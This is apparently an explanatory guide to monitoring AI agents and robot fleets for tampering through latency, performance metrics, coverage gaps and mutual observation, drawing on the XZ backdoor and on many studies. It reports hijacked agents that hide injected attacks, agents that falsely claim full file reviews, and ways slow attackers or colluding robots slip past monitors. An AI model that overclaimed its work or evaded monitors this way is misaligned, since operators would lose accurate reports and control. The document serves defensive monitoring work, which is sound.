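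| Situation | Standard deviation | Average added delay | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run is half a second slower | 4 s | 0.5 s | About 500 |
| The same, after correcting for tokens and tool calls | 1 s | 0.5 s | About 32 |
| Only one run in ten is half a second slower | 4 s | 0.05 s | About 50,000 |
| A login that barely varies is half a second slower | 0.02 s | 0.5 s | 1 |

The figures in the table are invented, but they show why splitting latency into parts is useful. Cutting the standard deviation to a quarter cuts the number of runs needed to a sixteenth. Averages work badly against a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the unaffected runs dilute the delay. For the login, a half-second delay is 25 standard deviations, so a single attempt is enough to detect it.

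### The XZ Utils backdoor

A delay of about that size led to the discovery of a serious backdoor in 2024. XZ Utils is a package of compression software for Linux and similar systems. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), a post to a security mailing list on 29 March, the database engineer Andres Freund reported that two releases of the package contained hidden malicious code. The code interfered with SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote computers. SSH does not use XZ Utils directly, but several versions of Linux modify it so that it loads the package's library. Freund had not finished analysing the code but thought it probably let an attacker in.

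Freund timed a login attempt with a username that did not exist. The server took 0.299 seconds to refuse it with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one, about 2.7 times as long.

Freund was running speed tests and wanted the machine as quiet as possible when he saw that SSH processes were using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts behind them were failing immediately. People often say instead that he noticed a slow login. He corrected that story the same day in a reply to a reader on the Linux news site LWN (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*).

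In an interview on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024), Freund said he was looking for a change of 1% or 2% in the speed of PostgreSQL, a database system, but his results were varying too much. The machine was connected to the internet, where strangers constantly try to guess logins, but rejecting them should have taken very little work. When he examined the SSH processes, he found they were spending their time in the compression library, which a login had no reason to use. He then remembered some odd memory errors involving the same library from about a month earlier. He stopped and restarted the investigation a couple of times, and he wasn't sure he would have pursued it without those earlier errors.

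The half-second delay stood out because a failed login is a short, simple task that takes about the same time on every attempt, and the machine was otherwise nearly idle. The extra time was almost all computation, which ruled out a slow network or a busy server elsewhere. Freund could also reproduce the delay on demand: one SSH command took about 0.5 seconds with the backdoor active and 0.01 seconds without it.

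Freund found the backdoor because he was curious about something that had little to do with his job that day, and no alarm went off at any point. The attackers had also made the backdoor unusually easy to notice, because their code spent most of the half second comparing disguised text with the names of functions in memory. Freund told the podcast Oxide and Friends that he probably wouldn't have noticed a delay of a few hundred microseconds.

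Something similar happened with software for AI agents in March 2026. Attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use models from many providers, to the main public index of Python software. The code stole passwords and access keys. It also had a bug that made it endlessly start copies of itself, as FutureSearch reported in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). An engineer at FutureSearch, which builds AI research tools, noticed that a powerful laptop had become almost unusable.

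The engineer asked Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to investigate. According to FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, it first attributed the suspicious commands to its own normal activity and found the malicious package only after more questions. FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads of the package in 46 minutes.

In both cases, a person noticed the tampering because the attackers' code was inefficient or faulty. Nobody knows how many efficient backdoors have gone unnoticed, so an operator can't infer from these cases how often timing reveals an attack. They do suggest an easy precaution, which is to time a few simple operations on an idle machine after every software update and compare their processor use with the previous version's.

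### Testing a detector on different models

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested whether a detector that works on one model also works on others. The dataset contains 1,198 traces, half of them tampered with. They come from agents doing research, data analysis, coding and planning tasks on six models from five developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

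Sanna reduced each trace to 51 numerical features. Ten described timing, such as the average length of a step, the longest pause and the total duration. The others covered the order of steps, the use of tools, and the size and flow of data. For each model, Sanna trained a random forest on about 160 traces, then tested it on about 40 new traces from each of the six models. Half the traces were normal, so guessing would classify 50% of them correctly.

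| How Sanna trained the detector | Accuracy on the model used in training | Accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|
| On one model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| On all six models, without telling it which model produced a trace | 89.8% | – |
| On all six models, with the model's identity as a 52nd feature | 90.6% | – |

The detectors trained on one model were useless on the others. This can happen if, for example, a detector learns from a fast model that steps longer than 4 seconds are suspicious. On a model whose steps normally take 6 seconds, it flags every trace, including the normal ones, so its accuracy is 50% when half the traces have been tampered with.

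Most of the detector's improvement came from training on examples from all six models, which raised its accuracy to 89.8%. Adding the model's identity raised it only to 90.6%, the figure Sanna emphasises. An operator who adopts a seventh model would have to collect new traces from it, including tampered ones, before expecting similar results. Even then, Sanna projects about 700 false alarms a day for an operator with 10,000 daily sessions.

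Sanna attributes the detectors' failure on other models to timing. Five of the ten timing features were unstable, meaning that their coefficient of variation across the six models was at least 80%, while none of the 15 features describing the order of steps was unstable. Timing is therefore a plausible cause, but Sanna did not test whether detectors retrained without the timing features would work on other models. The paper is also inconsistent, because its table of examples names two unstable timing features that are not in its list of the ten timing features.

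The experiment gives little reason to rely on timing alone, even when the model stays the same. A timing feature was the best single indicator of tampering for only one model, Grok 4.1. For that model, the average step duration in tampered traces differed from that in normal traces by 0.22 standard deviations. If the averages follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing. The detectors did well by combining many weak signals.

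Sanna also simulated the tampering. To imitate poisoned training data, Sanna put three to five malicious examples in the agent's instructions, which is closer to editing a system prompt than to training a backdoor into the model. For the other type of attack, Sanna replaced tools with versions that sent data to a simulated outside server before returning their results. Sanna left out tampering with model weights, arguing that detecting it requires inspecting the model instead of monitoring its behaviour.

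Sanna also checked every tampered trace before including it. The trigger had to have worked, the agent had to have attempted the theft, and at least two features had to be more than one standard deviation from the average for normal traces. The last condition excludes attacks that leave the telemetry unchanged, but it is easy to meet. If all 51 features followed a bell curve, a normal trace would have about 16 that far from the average. The first two conditions probably matter more, because they mean the 92.7% does not cover backdoors that are still dormant.

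Sanna's timing results mix differences between models with differences between providers. Sanna reached all six models through OpenRouter, a service that passed the requests to different companies' computers, so a timing feature might vary because of a provider's hardware, distance or workload that day. Sanna acknowledges this and suggests running the models on identical machines to separate the causes. Until someone does, an operator should assume that changing the provider can disrupt a timing detector as much as changing the model, and keep a separate baseline for each combination of model and provider.

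## Reading a fall in performance

A tampered agent can work at its usual speed but do its job worse. An operator can look for this by tracking how often the agent completes its tasks, along with the errors, repeated steps and corrections that tend to accompany bad work. This can raise false alarms, because agents often fail for ordinary reasons, and it can miss hijacked agents, many of which complete both the user's task and the attacker's.

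### Measures of performance

Task success, the share of runs that achieve what the user asked for, is the most direct measure of performance, but someone has to know the right result to calculate it. The other measures come from the trace or from the people who use the agent's work.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Correct results ÷ results checked | Harder tasks |
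| Error rate | Failed calls ÷ all calls | An outage at a website or database |
| Retries | Calls repeated after an error ÷ all calls | A provider's limit on requests |
| Loops | Runs that repeat steps without progress ÷ all runs | Tasks that need one tool many times |
| Cost per task | Total cost ÷ tasks completed | New prices or longer documents |
| Human corrections | Results that people changed ÷ results they reviewed | More careful or less careful reviewers |

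The meaning of a change in a metric depends on its denominator. If reviewers correct 10 of 100 invoice summaries one month and 5 of 50 the next, the number of corrections has halved, but the agent is no better because the correction rate is still 10%. Cost per completed task rises when runs become more expensive or when more of them fail. If 100 runs cost $10 in total, each completed task costs 10.9 cents when 92 succeed and 11.8 cents when 85 do.

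Unproductive loops are hard to count because an agent may have a good reason to call the same tool repeatedly. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, collected 1,575 traces from a stock market assistant and found 57 that looped without making progress. Their best detector finds repeated sequences of steps, then uses embeddings to check whether the steps produced similar output. It caught 86% of the bad loops, and 62% of its alarms were correct. A detector that only looked for repeated sequences caught 88%, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on these same traces, so both methods would probably do worse on new ones.

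### When the right answer arrives late or never

An invoice agent may approve a wrong bill in March that nobody notices until an audit in June. Until then, the March runs look better than they were. The operator should compare runs of the same age, for example by comparing the shares of February's and March's approvals that were found to be wrong within 30 days. This makes the comparison fair but delays every alarm by at least 30 days.

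Checking a random sample of runs by hand gives a quicker answer. The sample has to be random because users mostly report obvious mistakes. The operator can also give the agent test tasks with known answers, such as old invoices that someone has already checked. These tasks can reveal an altered system prompt or a substituted model, but not instructions hidden in one supplier's new invoices.

A second language model can also judge the results. Suppose the judge flags 90% of bad results and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the true failure rate rises from 8% to 15%, the measured rate rises from 11.8% to 17.8%. Both measured rates are too high, and the measured increase is slightly too small. Updating the judge can also change the measured rate even if the agent stays the same.

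An operator can find the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with a person's. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether agents had opened a tampered file and whether they had refused to follow it. A person independently labelled 50 runs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 for the first judgement and 0.96 for the second. The quality of an answer is often harder to judge than whether an agent opened a file, so judges that grade answers may agree with people much less.

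### Detecting ordinary failures from traces

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tested whether a detector can recognise bad runs without seeing the right answers. They used two systems in which several agents share the work: a stock market assistant, with 4,275 traces, and a research and writing assistant, with 894. (Their counts of normal and abnormal stock market traces add up to 4,725, and the test results fit that larger number.)

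A run was labelled abnormal if it left the path an expert had set out for the request, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. These were ordinary failures, and none came from an attack.

The researchers reduced each trace to 16 features describing its tokens, latency, path, prompts and model. They trained XGBoost on runs labelled normal or abnormal. They trained support vector data description (SVDD) on normal runs alone; it draws a boundary around those runs and flags any run outside it. The false-positive rates below are derived from the published results.

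| Detector | System | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Stock market | 98.0% | 0.4% |
| XGBoost | Research and writing | 94.8% | 12% |
| SVDD | Stock market | 96.5% | 3% |
| SVDD | Research and writing | 89.6% | 24% |

The accuracies are less impressive than they look. More than 60% of the runs in both datasets were abnormal, so a detector that flagged every run would have been right more than 60% of the time. Most runs in everyday use are normal, so the false-positive rate matters more than accuracy. SVDD flagged about a quarter of the normal research and writing runs.

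Features of the path, such as the number of steps and tool calls, influenced both detectors more than latency did. This is at least partly because of how the runs were labeled. A run that called a tool twice was abnormal by definition, and the second call also raised its tool count. This result is therefore weak evidence that path features are more useful than latency for detecting other kinds of failure, including tampering.

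The XGBoost detector missed 13 of the 438 abnormal stock market runs in the test set, and the SVDD detector missed the same 13 and three more. According to Pathak and colleagues, the hard cases were runs that drifted onto a short wrong path without looping or recording an error, so their features stayed close to normal values. A hijacked agent that makes one harmful call and then continues its task would probably look much the same.

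### How much of the user's task hijacked agents complete

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) and its successors provide the best evidence on how often tampering makes an agent's work worse. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The tests in these benchmarks place malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, then check separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's.

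Researchers call the share of user tasks that an agent completes "utility". As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, "utility under attack" is the average utility over all pairings of a user's task with an injected one. It therefore includes both runs in which the agent ignored the injection and runs in which the attacker succeeded.

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured utility under AgentDojo's standard attack. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of attack on longer tasks (7.1 steps on average instead of 3.5). The last column of this table shows what utility under attack would be if every hijacked run failed the user's task and the other runs went as usual.

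| Test | Model | Utility without attack | Attacks that succeeded | Utility under attack | Utility if every hijacked run failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Qwen3-235B | 90% | 38% | 55% | 56% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 42% | 40% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o mini | 70% | 20% | 55% | 56% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53% | 38% | 56% | 33% |
| AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 21% | 57% | 41% |
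| AgentDyn | GPT-5.1 | 62% | 5% | 50% | 59% |

On AgentDojo, utility fell about as far as it would if nearly every hijacking stopped the agent from completing a user task it would otherwise have completed. On AgentDyn, attackers hijacked GPT-4o just as often as they hijacked Qwen3-235B on AgentDojo, but GPT-4o's utility didn't fall at all. Many of its hijacked runs must have completed the user's task too.

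By contrast, GPT-5.1's utility fell by 12 percentage points although only 5% of attacks succeeded, so most of the fall must have come from runs in which the attack failed, or from chance. The AgentDyn figures without attack come from only 60 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

Attackers can also choose wording that leaves the user's task intact. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) adapted the injected text in AgentDyn and found 101 versions that hijacked the agent. With 82 of them, the agent still completed the user's task.

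Ning and colleagues studied a different route, poisoned "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent installs for specialised work. In five of the six agents compared on task success, poisoned skills changed the success rate by between −6 and +2 percentage points. The sixth, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, fell from 61% to 48%. The researchers attribute this fall to refusals, because an agent that rejects a suspicious skill also loses its useful parts. A fall in performance can therefore mean that the agent is resisting an attack.

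When the malicious content was in the skill from the start, the agents completed the user's task 48% of the time on average if the attack succeeded, and 44% of the time if it failed (calculated from the published figures). An operator who knew that a task had failed would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the attack had succeeded.

Human corrections may be no more help. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. In 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also met set criteria, which always included hiding the attack. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary, so a user who reads the summary sees nothing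 to correct.

These tests can't show how often real attacks lower performance, because the researchers and contestants chose the attacks. But they show that an agent can serve an attacker for a long time without its success rate falling. Even when an attack harms the agent's work, average performance may fall only slightly if attacks are rare. Qwen3-235B's 34-point fall in AgentDojo was measured with an attack in every run. If only one run in 100 contained an attack, the fall would be about a third of a point.

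### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure leaves set limits. The classical version, the Shewhart chart, usually sets the limits three standard deviations above and below the baseline average. Suppose an agent normally fails 8% of its runs, and the operator counts failures in batches of 100. The standard deviation is 2.7 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 16%. If the failure rate rises to 15%, roughly two batches in three will still be within the limits.

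A Shewhart chart judges each batch separately, so it raises no alarm when several batches in a row are each slightly bad. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence across batches. It detects a rise in failures from 8% to 15% as follows.

1. Give each result a score that reflects how much better it fits the higher failure rate. A failure scores ln(0.15 / 0.08) = +0.629, where ln is the natural logarithm. A success scores ln(0.85 / 0.92) = −0.079.

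2. Start a running total at zero and add each score as the result comes in. If the total drops below zero, set it back to zero, so that a long run of good results can't offset later failures.

3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold, here 4.

This is how the total might change over six runs.

| Run | Result | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | −0.079 | 0 |
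| 2 | Failure | +0.629 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Success | −0.079 | 0.55 |
| 4 | Success | −0.079 | 0.47 |
| 5 | Failure | +0.629 | 1.10 |
| 6 | Success | −0.079 | 1.02 |

At the normal failure rate, the average score is 0.08 × 0.629 − 0.92 × 0.079, or about −0.0225, so the total keeps returning to zero. At a failure rate of 15%, the average score is about +0.0270 and the total tends to climb. Standard approximations give the average number of runs before an alarm, where *h* is the threshold and *e* is about 2.718:

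- after the failure rate rises to 15%: (*h* + *e*^(−*h*) − 1) / 0.0270 ≈ 110 runs
- while the failure rate stays at 8%: (*e*^*h* − *h* − 1) / 0.0225 ≈ 2,200 runs

Both figures are slightly low, because the formulas ignore how far the last failure carries the total past the threshold. For an agent that handles 20 invoices a day, they mean that the operator detects the change in five or six days and gets a false alarm about every 110 days. If the operator learns the right answers 30 days late, detection takes five weeks. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

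The rule works best for the size of change it was designed for. If failures rise only to 10%, the average score is still negative, so an alarm takes about 560 runs. As with latency, the runs may not be independent. A website outage can cause ten failures in a row, and seven are enough to raise the total from zero to above 4.

### A backdoor that fires once in 1,000 runs

Suppose a backdoor makes the agent fail whenever its trigger appears, and the trigger appears in one run in 1,000. The overall failure rate rises from 8% to 0.999 × 8% + 0.001 × 100%, or 8.092%. The running total in the CUSUM example would behave almost exactly as it would without the backdoor.

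The formula used for latency also gives the number of runs needed to detect this change. The standard deviation of a single result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, is √(0.08 × 0.92), or 0.27. The increase is 0.00092, so the operator needs (2.8 × 0.27 / 0.00092)², or about 680,000 runs. At 20 invoices a day, that would take 93 years, and the backdoor would have fired about 680 times by then. Benchmark scores usually don't reveal backdoors for a similar reason, since few test questions contain the trigger.

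Investigating individual failures is more promising than watching the average, but there are about 80 ordinary failures for every one the backdoor causes. Sorting failures by supplier, document type or tool can help if the trigger is concentrated in one group. If the trigger appears in every invoice from one small supplier, that supplier's failure rate rises from 8% to 100%, and a few invoices are enough to reveal the change. None of these methods works if the agent appears to succeed when the backdoor fires, for example because nobody checks the bill it approved.

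### When normal behaviour keeps changing

CUSUM and Shewhart charts assume a stable baseline, but agents that remember things and talk to each other change as they learn. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts control charts to groups of such agents. Its monitor regularly sends every agent the same questions and turns the answers into embeddings. It measures how much the answers differ between agents and over time, then condenses the differences into one number for the whole system at each time point. A Shewhart chart tracks that number.

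The monitor works without the right answers, so it is useful when they arrive late or never. However, it detects changes in behaviour, and a change may be an improvement.

In a simulation, five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, 10 of which had answers that changed over time. The chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned when its baseline was fixed at the start, but recalculating the baseline from the latest 200 steps mostly prevented them.

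One agent was then made to give a planted false answer up to 75% of the time. The chart raised an alarm when the agent changed its behaviour over 10 steps. When the change took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the behaviour and the readings mostly stayed inside them. In this slower attack, the other agents' accuracy fell gradually and ended lower than after the sudden one.

A performance baseline can slowly absorb tampering, just as a latency baseline can. Helm and colleagues prove, for an idealised system, that a chart with a moving baseline loses its power to detect a lasting shift once the shift fills the baseline period. CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from recent data. With a fixed baseline, it adds up legitimate changes until they cause a false alarm. Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss a sufficiently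 slow attacker, but they have not proved it.

Their chart isn't ready for live use. The researchers calculated its readings after each simulation ended, using data from the whole run, and the chart doesn't identify which agent changed. Forty of their 50 questions had answers that never change. Once an agent has learned those answers, it has no legitimate reason to drift away from them, so an operator can score those questions against a fixed baseline and keep the moving baseline for everything else.

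## Finding gaps in coverage

A tampered agent may leave out part of its work. For example, a patrol robot might never enter one corridor, a code scanner might skip a file, or a monitoring agent might detect a fault without raising a warning. Telemetry can also have gaps when a logger stops or a radio link drops out. If the telemetry is intact, the operator can find skipped work by comparing it with the work the agent was assigned. But if telemetry is missing, the operator can't tell whether the agent did the work, and can easily mistake a broken logger for a period when nothing happened.

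### Why an omission is hard to see

A trace lists what an agent did, so an agent that scans 49 of 50 files leaves 49 normal entries and no error. The run is perhaps 2% shorter than usual, which is well within normal variation. Someone would notice the missing file only by comparing the trace with a list of all 50.

The instructions for *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that looks for patterns in large collections of agent traces, warn that a search cannot match something absent. To find a missing step, they recommend imagining the text it would have produced and searching for that. Runs without a match are then worth examining.

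Language models that judge other models' work also have difficulty noticing what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the kind of medical notes that AI models draft from consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and measured how reliably a judge scored the flawed note lower, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

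Rewording the question and taking votes made little difference. Having the model list the facts in the conversation and then check the note for each one helped more. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions at a false-positive rate of 2.7%, and another caught 37% at 6.2%. The model had to work out its list from a conversation, but the operator of a code scanner can copy a list of files from the disk and compare it exactly.

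The operator should finalize the checklist before the run starts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 95 failed runs by groups of agents, includes this among the few controls that would have addressed the failures. It also guards against tampering, since a hijacked agent that writes its own checklist can leave an item off it.

### How much untampered agents leave out

Agents often skip part of their work even when no attacker is involved. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five tasks, such as a security audit, that involved reviewing a set of files. A file counted as opened if the agent's tools returned even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

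In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent's report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Operators therefore need to measure coverage from the tool calls, not from the agent's report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so gaps may be rarer in easier work.

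An alert for every unopened file would have fired in two-thirds of these runs, none of which involved an attack. It is more suspicious when the agent repeatedly skips the same file. Suppose an agent normally skips any given file in 10% of runs. If the skips are independent, it has a one-in-a-million chance of skipping a particular file six times in a row, and about a one-in-5,000 chance of doing so for at least one of 200 files. But an uncompromised agent may habitually skip certain files, such as very long ones. Running a trusted copy of the agent on the same files would show whether it skips them too.

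An agent can also open a file without reading all of it. In 18% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, so the operator should record how much of each file the agent received.

A missing warning is harder to detect, because the agent may have read all the evidence and still not reported the problem. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents that had read all the evidence for a planted defect reported it 83% of the time. An operator can also plant harmless faults. An agent that normally reports 83% of them would miss five in a row by chance only about once in 7,000 attempts. This test would detect an agent that has stopped reporting faults in general, but not a backdoor that suppresses one particular warning.

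### Comparing each step with successful runs

Some tasks, such as handling customers' requests, have no checklist because each request may need different steps. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested whether a detector can find failures in such tasks by comparing an agent's runs with successful ones.

In one study, agents served simulated airline and retail customers, and a run succeeded if the database ended in the correct state. The researchers replayed 596 failed runs to find the step that made the correct result impossible. Only 66 runs had such a step, and in the other 530 the agent had stopped while it could still have finished the job, which the researchers call an omission.

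The proportion of failures that contained a step that ruled out success depends heavily on the task and the model. With the same model, it was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks. With a different model, it was 87% for a set of telecoms tasks.

The detector uses the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. It works as follows.

1. Record the activations just before each step of the successful runs, and calculate the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each one.

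2. For each step of a new run, calculate how far each activation *h* is from its average, (*h* − *μ*) / *σ*. Square these distances, average them and take the square root. The result is the step's typical distance from normal, in standard deviations.

3. Give the run the score of its most unusual step, and raise an alarm if that score exceeds a limit set from the successful runs.

The detector needs no examples of failure. Naagarajan and Streif compared it with simpler methods on 660 runs, 64 of them successful.

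| What the detector measured | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated steps | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Meaning of the text, from embeddings | 0.551 |
| A language model's estimate that the run failed | 0.433 |

Loop detectors find little when an agent just stops. The language-model judge did no better than guessing, partly because successful runs and runs with omissions can end with the same transfer to a human. On failures without even a tool error, the activation detector's AUROC fell to 0.624.

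At a false-positive rate of 10%, 25% of the detector's alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% would be correct if 1% of runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the detector to decide which runs people review first.

The method is even further from being able to detect tampering. None of the failures in the study came from an attack, and the method needs access to the model's activations, which an operator who rents a model usually doesn't have. The agents also succeeded in fewer than one run in ten, so the baseline for normal work comes from a small and perhaps unusual set of runs. An operator who can check the final state of the database, as the researchers did to label the runs, should do that first.

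### How long a patrol can leave a place unvisited

A patrol's map shows which cells the robots should visit, but if they move at random, no visit has a due time. Suppose they patrol 200 cells and visit each one every 20 minutes on average. If the visits are independent, the chance that a given cell has gone unvisited for at least *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/20), which falls to 1% at 20 × ln 100, or about 92 minutes.

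A limit of 92 minutes works for one cell but not for the whole map, because at any given time an average of two of the 200 cells would exceed it. To keep the chance of a false alarm across the map to 1%, the operator has to reduce the chance for each cell to about 0.01 / 200, or 0.00005. This requires a limit of 20 × ln 20,000, or about 198 minutes.

Even this limit is right only for a single check of the map. The robots make about 14,400 visits a day, and each visit starts a new interval with a 0.00005 probability of exceeding the 198-minute limit by chance. An operator who watches continuously would therefore get 14,400 × 0.00005, or about 0.7 false alarms a day. To reduce that to one every 100 days, the operator would have to raise the limit to about 284 minutes.

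If a robot on a fixed timetable is due at 14:20, the operator knows by 14:21 that something is wrong. But an outsider who watches for a few days can learn the timetable and arrive between visits. One compromise is to choose each interval at random between 10 and 30 minutes. Visits still average 20 minutes apart, and the operator can raise an alarm soon after 30 minutes pass without one. However, an intruder who sees the robot leave has at least 10 minutes before it returns.

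One robot's missed visits can be hard to notice when other robots cover the same cells. Suppose four robots share the random patrol equally and one of them stops visiting a certain cell. The average interval between visits there rises only from 20 minutes to 27, because the other three still visit. The operator should therefore count visits separately for each robot and cell. Each robot should visit each cell every 80 minutes on average. With 800 robot-cell pairs, even a normal patrol has a 1% chance at any given moment of showing an absence of about 15 hours somewhere on the map.

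### Robots that check one another's positions

All these calculations assume that the robots went where they reported. A compromised robot can leave its route, enter a forbidden area and keep reporting the positions in its plan. *Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks* (Wardega, Tron and Li, 2019) proposed using the other robots as witnesses. Researchers now call the attack a plan-deviation attack and the defence co-observation.

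A central controller plans every robot's route, so it can work out which robots should see each other and when. During the patrol, each robot reports the others it sees. The controller raises an alarm if an expected sighting doesn't happen or if a robot turns up where it shouldn't be.

Ordinary routes rarely produce enough sightings to catch a compromised robot. When Wardega and colleagues planned routes on 8-by-8 grids, a compromised robot could reach a forbidden square unnoticed in more than 90% of cases. A schedule guarantees detection only if every detour into a forbidden area would change at least one sighting. The guarantee assumes that only one robot is compromised and that it can't move faster than the others.

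Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*, express this as a limit on distance. A robot can make an undetected detour between two sightings only if it has time to travel from the first sighting to the forbidden place and on to the second. Suppose its top speed is 1 metre a second, and a forbidden door is 12 metres from the first sighting and 14 metres from the second. The detour takes at least 26 seconds, so the robot could make it undetected if the sightings are 30 seconds apart, but would miss the second sighting if they are 24 seconds apart. The planner should base this calculation on the fastest speed the motors allow, because an attacker may remove a speed limit set in software.

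Wardega and colleagues allowed the robots up to five extra time steps to reach their destinations, but did not measure how much less efficient the secure schedules were. Finding a secure plan was often impractical. On the smallest grids, with two robots, the search secured 36 of the 38 vulnerable plans. With five robots on 15-by-15 grids, it secured 7 of 50 and reached the two-hour limit on each of the other 43.

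In Yang and Tron's tests, three robots mapping an area of 10 by 10 metres had to leave one corner unexplored to keep their appointments, and one of them also needed an extra checkpoint, such as a fixed camera. Keeping the efficient routes instead required three extra robots to move between them as witnesses, which doubled the size of the fleet.

A method with less overhead keeps the ordinary routes but tells the robots only the next part of the plan. *HoLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) considers a cautious attacker who leaves the route only when certain that nobody will notice. An attacker who doesn't know where the other robots will be may never be certain. The controller checks each part of the plan before sending it and shortens it if it reveals enough for the attacker to be certain.

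The researchers tested this on grids of 32 by 32 squares with 10 to 100 robots. When other robots saw the compromised robot at least every 10 time steps, the check confirmed that a cautious attacker would never have a safe opportunity. For the robots seen least often, it confirmed this in only 81% of cases. Checking a plan for 100 robots took an average of about two minutes on one processor core. Short announcements also leave robots less able to cope with network delays.

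The guarantee doesn't cover bold attackers, who are willing to risk being seen. With 100 robots, the system missed 22% of bold attacks, whereas a controller that relied on the robots' own position reports missed nearly all of them. Detection was worse with fewer robots because they met less often.

The method can handle several compromised robots, but only if they don't cooperate. Two cooperating robots could each falsely report that the other is behaving normally, and a compromised robot could also falsely report that an uncompromised one is misbehaving. Co-observation may also fail if false satellite signals shift a whole swarm together, because the robots still see each other in the expected places.

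### When the telemetry itself is missing

A logger should send regular heartbeats, messages that confirm a component is responding, even when it has no events to record, so that the operator can distinguish an idle system from one that has failed. But a heartbeat shows only that something is sending messages, and a hijacked agent can send them on time while neglecting its work.

Sequence numbers reveal individual missing records. If records 41, 42 and 44 arrive, record 43 is missing. An attacker who controls the program that numbers the records can delete one and renumber the rest, so a separate gateway should assign the numbers. Sequence numbers also can't reveal records missing from the end of a run, because no later record exposes the gap. A closing record that states the total makes these losses detectable, and a run without one needs investigation.

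Radio links lose messages even when nobody interferes with them. The normal loss rate depends on distance, terrain, antennas and other transmitters, so the operator has to measure it on the robot's usual routes. Suppose a drone sends one heartbeat a second, and the operator raises an alarm after five missed in a row. If losses are independent, this rule causes about one false alarm every ten years of flight when each heartbeat has a 2% chance of being lost, and about 22 a day when the chance is 20%.

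Real losses tend to come in clusters. A drone that loses 2% of its heartbeats overall may lose all of them for ten seconds whenever it passes behind a certain building. The operator should therefore keep a separate baseline for each part of the route and check whether other drones lose contact in the same place.

Storing telemetry on the drone as well as transmitting it helps to explain a gap. If the radio failed, the stored copy should still contain the missing records. If they are missing there too, a radio fault can't be the whole explanation, and the operator should check whether the logger failed or the records were deliberately deleted.

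An operator can also have a robot stopped when it goes silent. In *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025), robots regularly check one another's logs by replaying the recorded sensor readings and comparing the resulting commands with the recorded ones. Each robot must collect one more approval than the largest number of compromised robots the system is designed to withstand, so at least one approval comes from an honest robot. If the approvals don't arrive in time, a small trusted chip puts the robot into a safe mode, for example by cutting power to its motors. A compromised robot therefore can't avoid inspection by ignoring requests or moving out of range.

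Gandhi and colleagues simulated 25 robots travelling to a destination while one of them sent false positions for the others. Without the checks, the other robots stayed away from the destination to avoid collisions that would not have happened. With checks every few seconds, the chip soon disabled the compromised robot and the others arrived. No uncompromised robot went into safe mode in any simulation, but a robot that lost radio contact for long enough would. Going into safe mode may be acceptable in a warehouse, where a robot can stop, but a drone needs a safe mode that lets it land.

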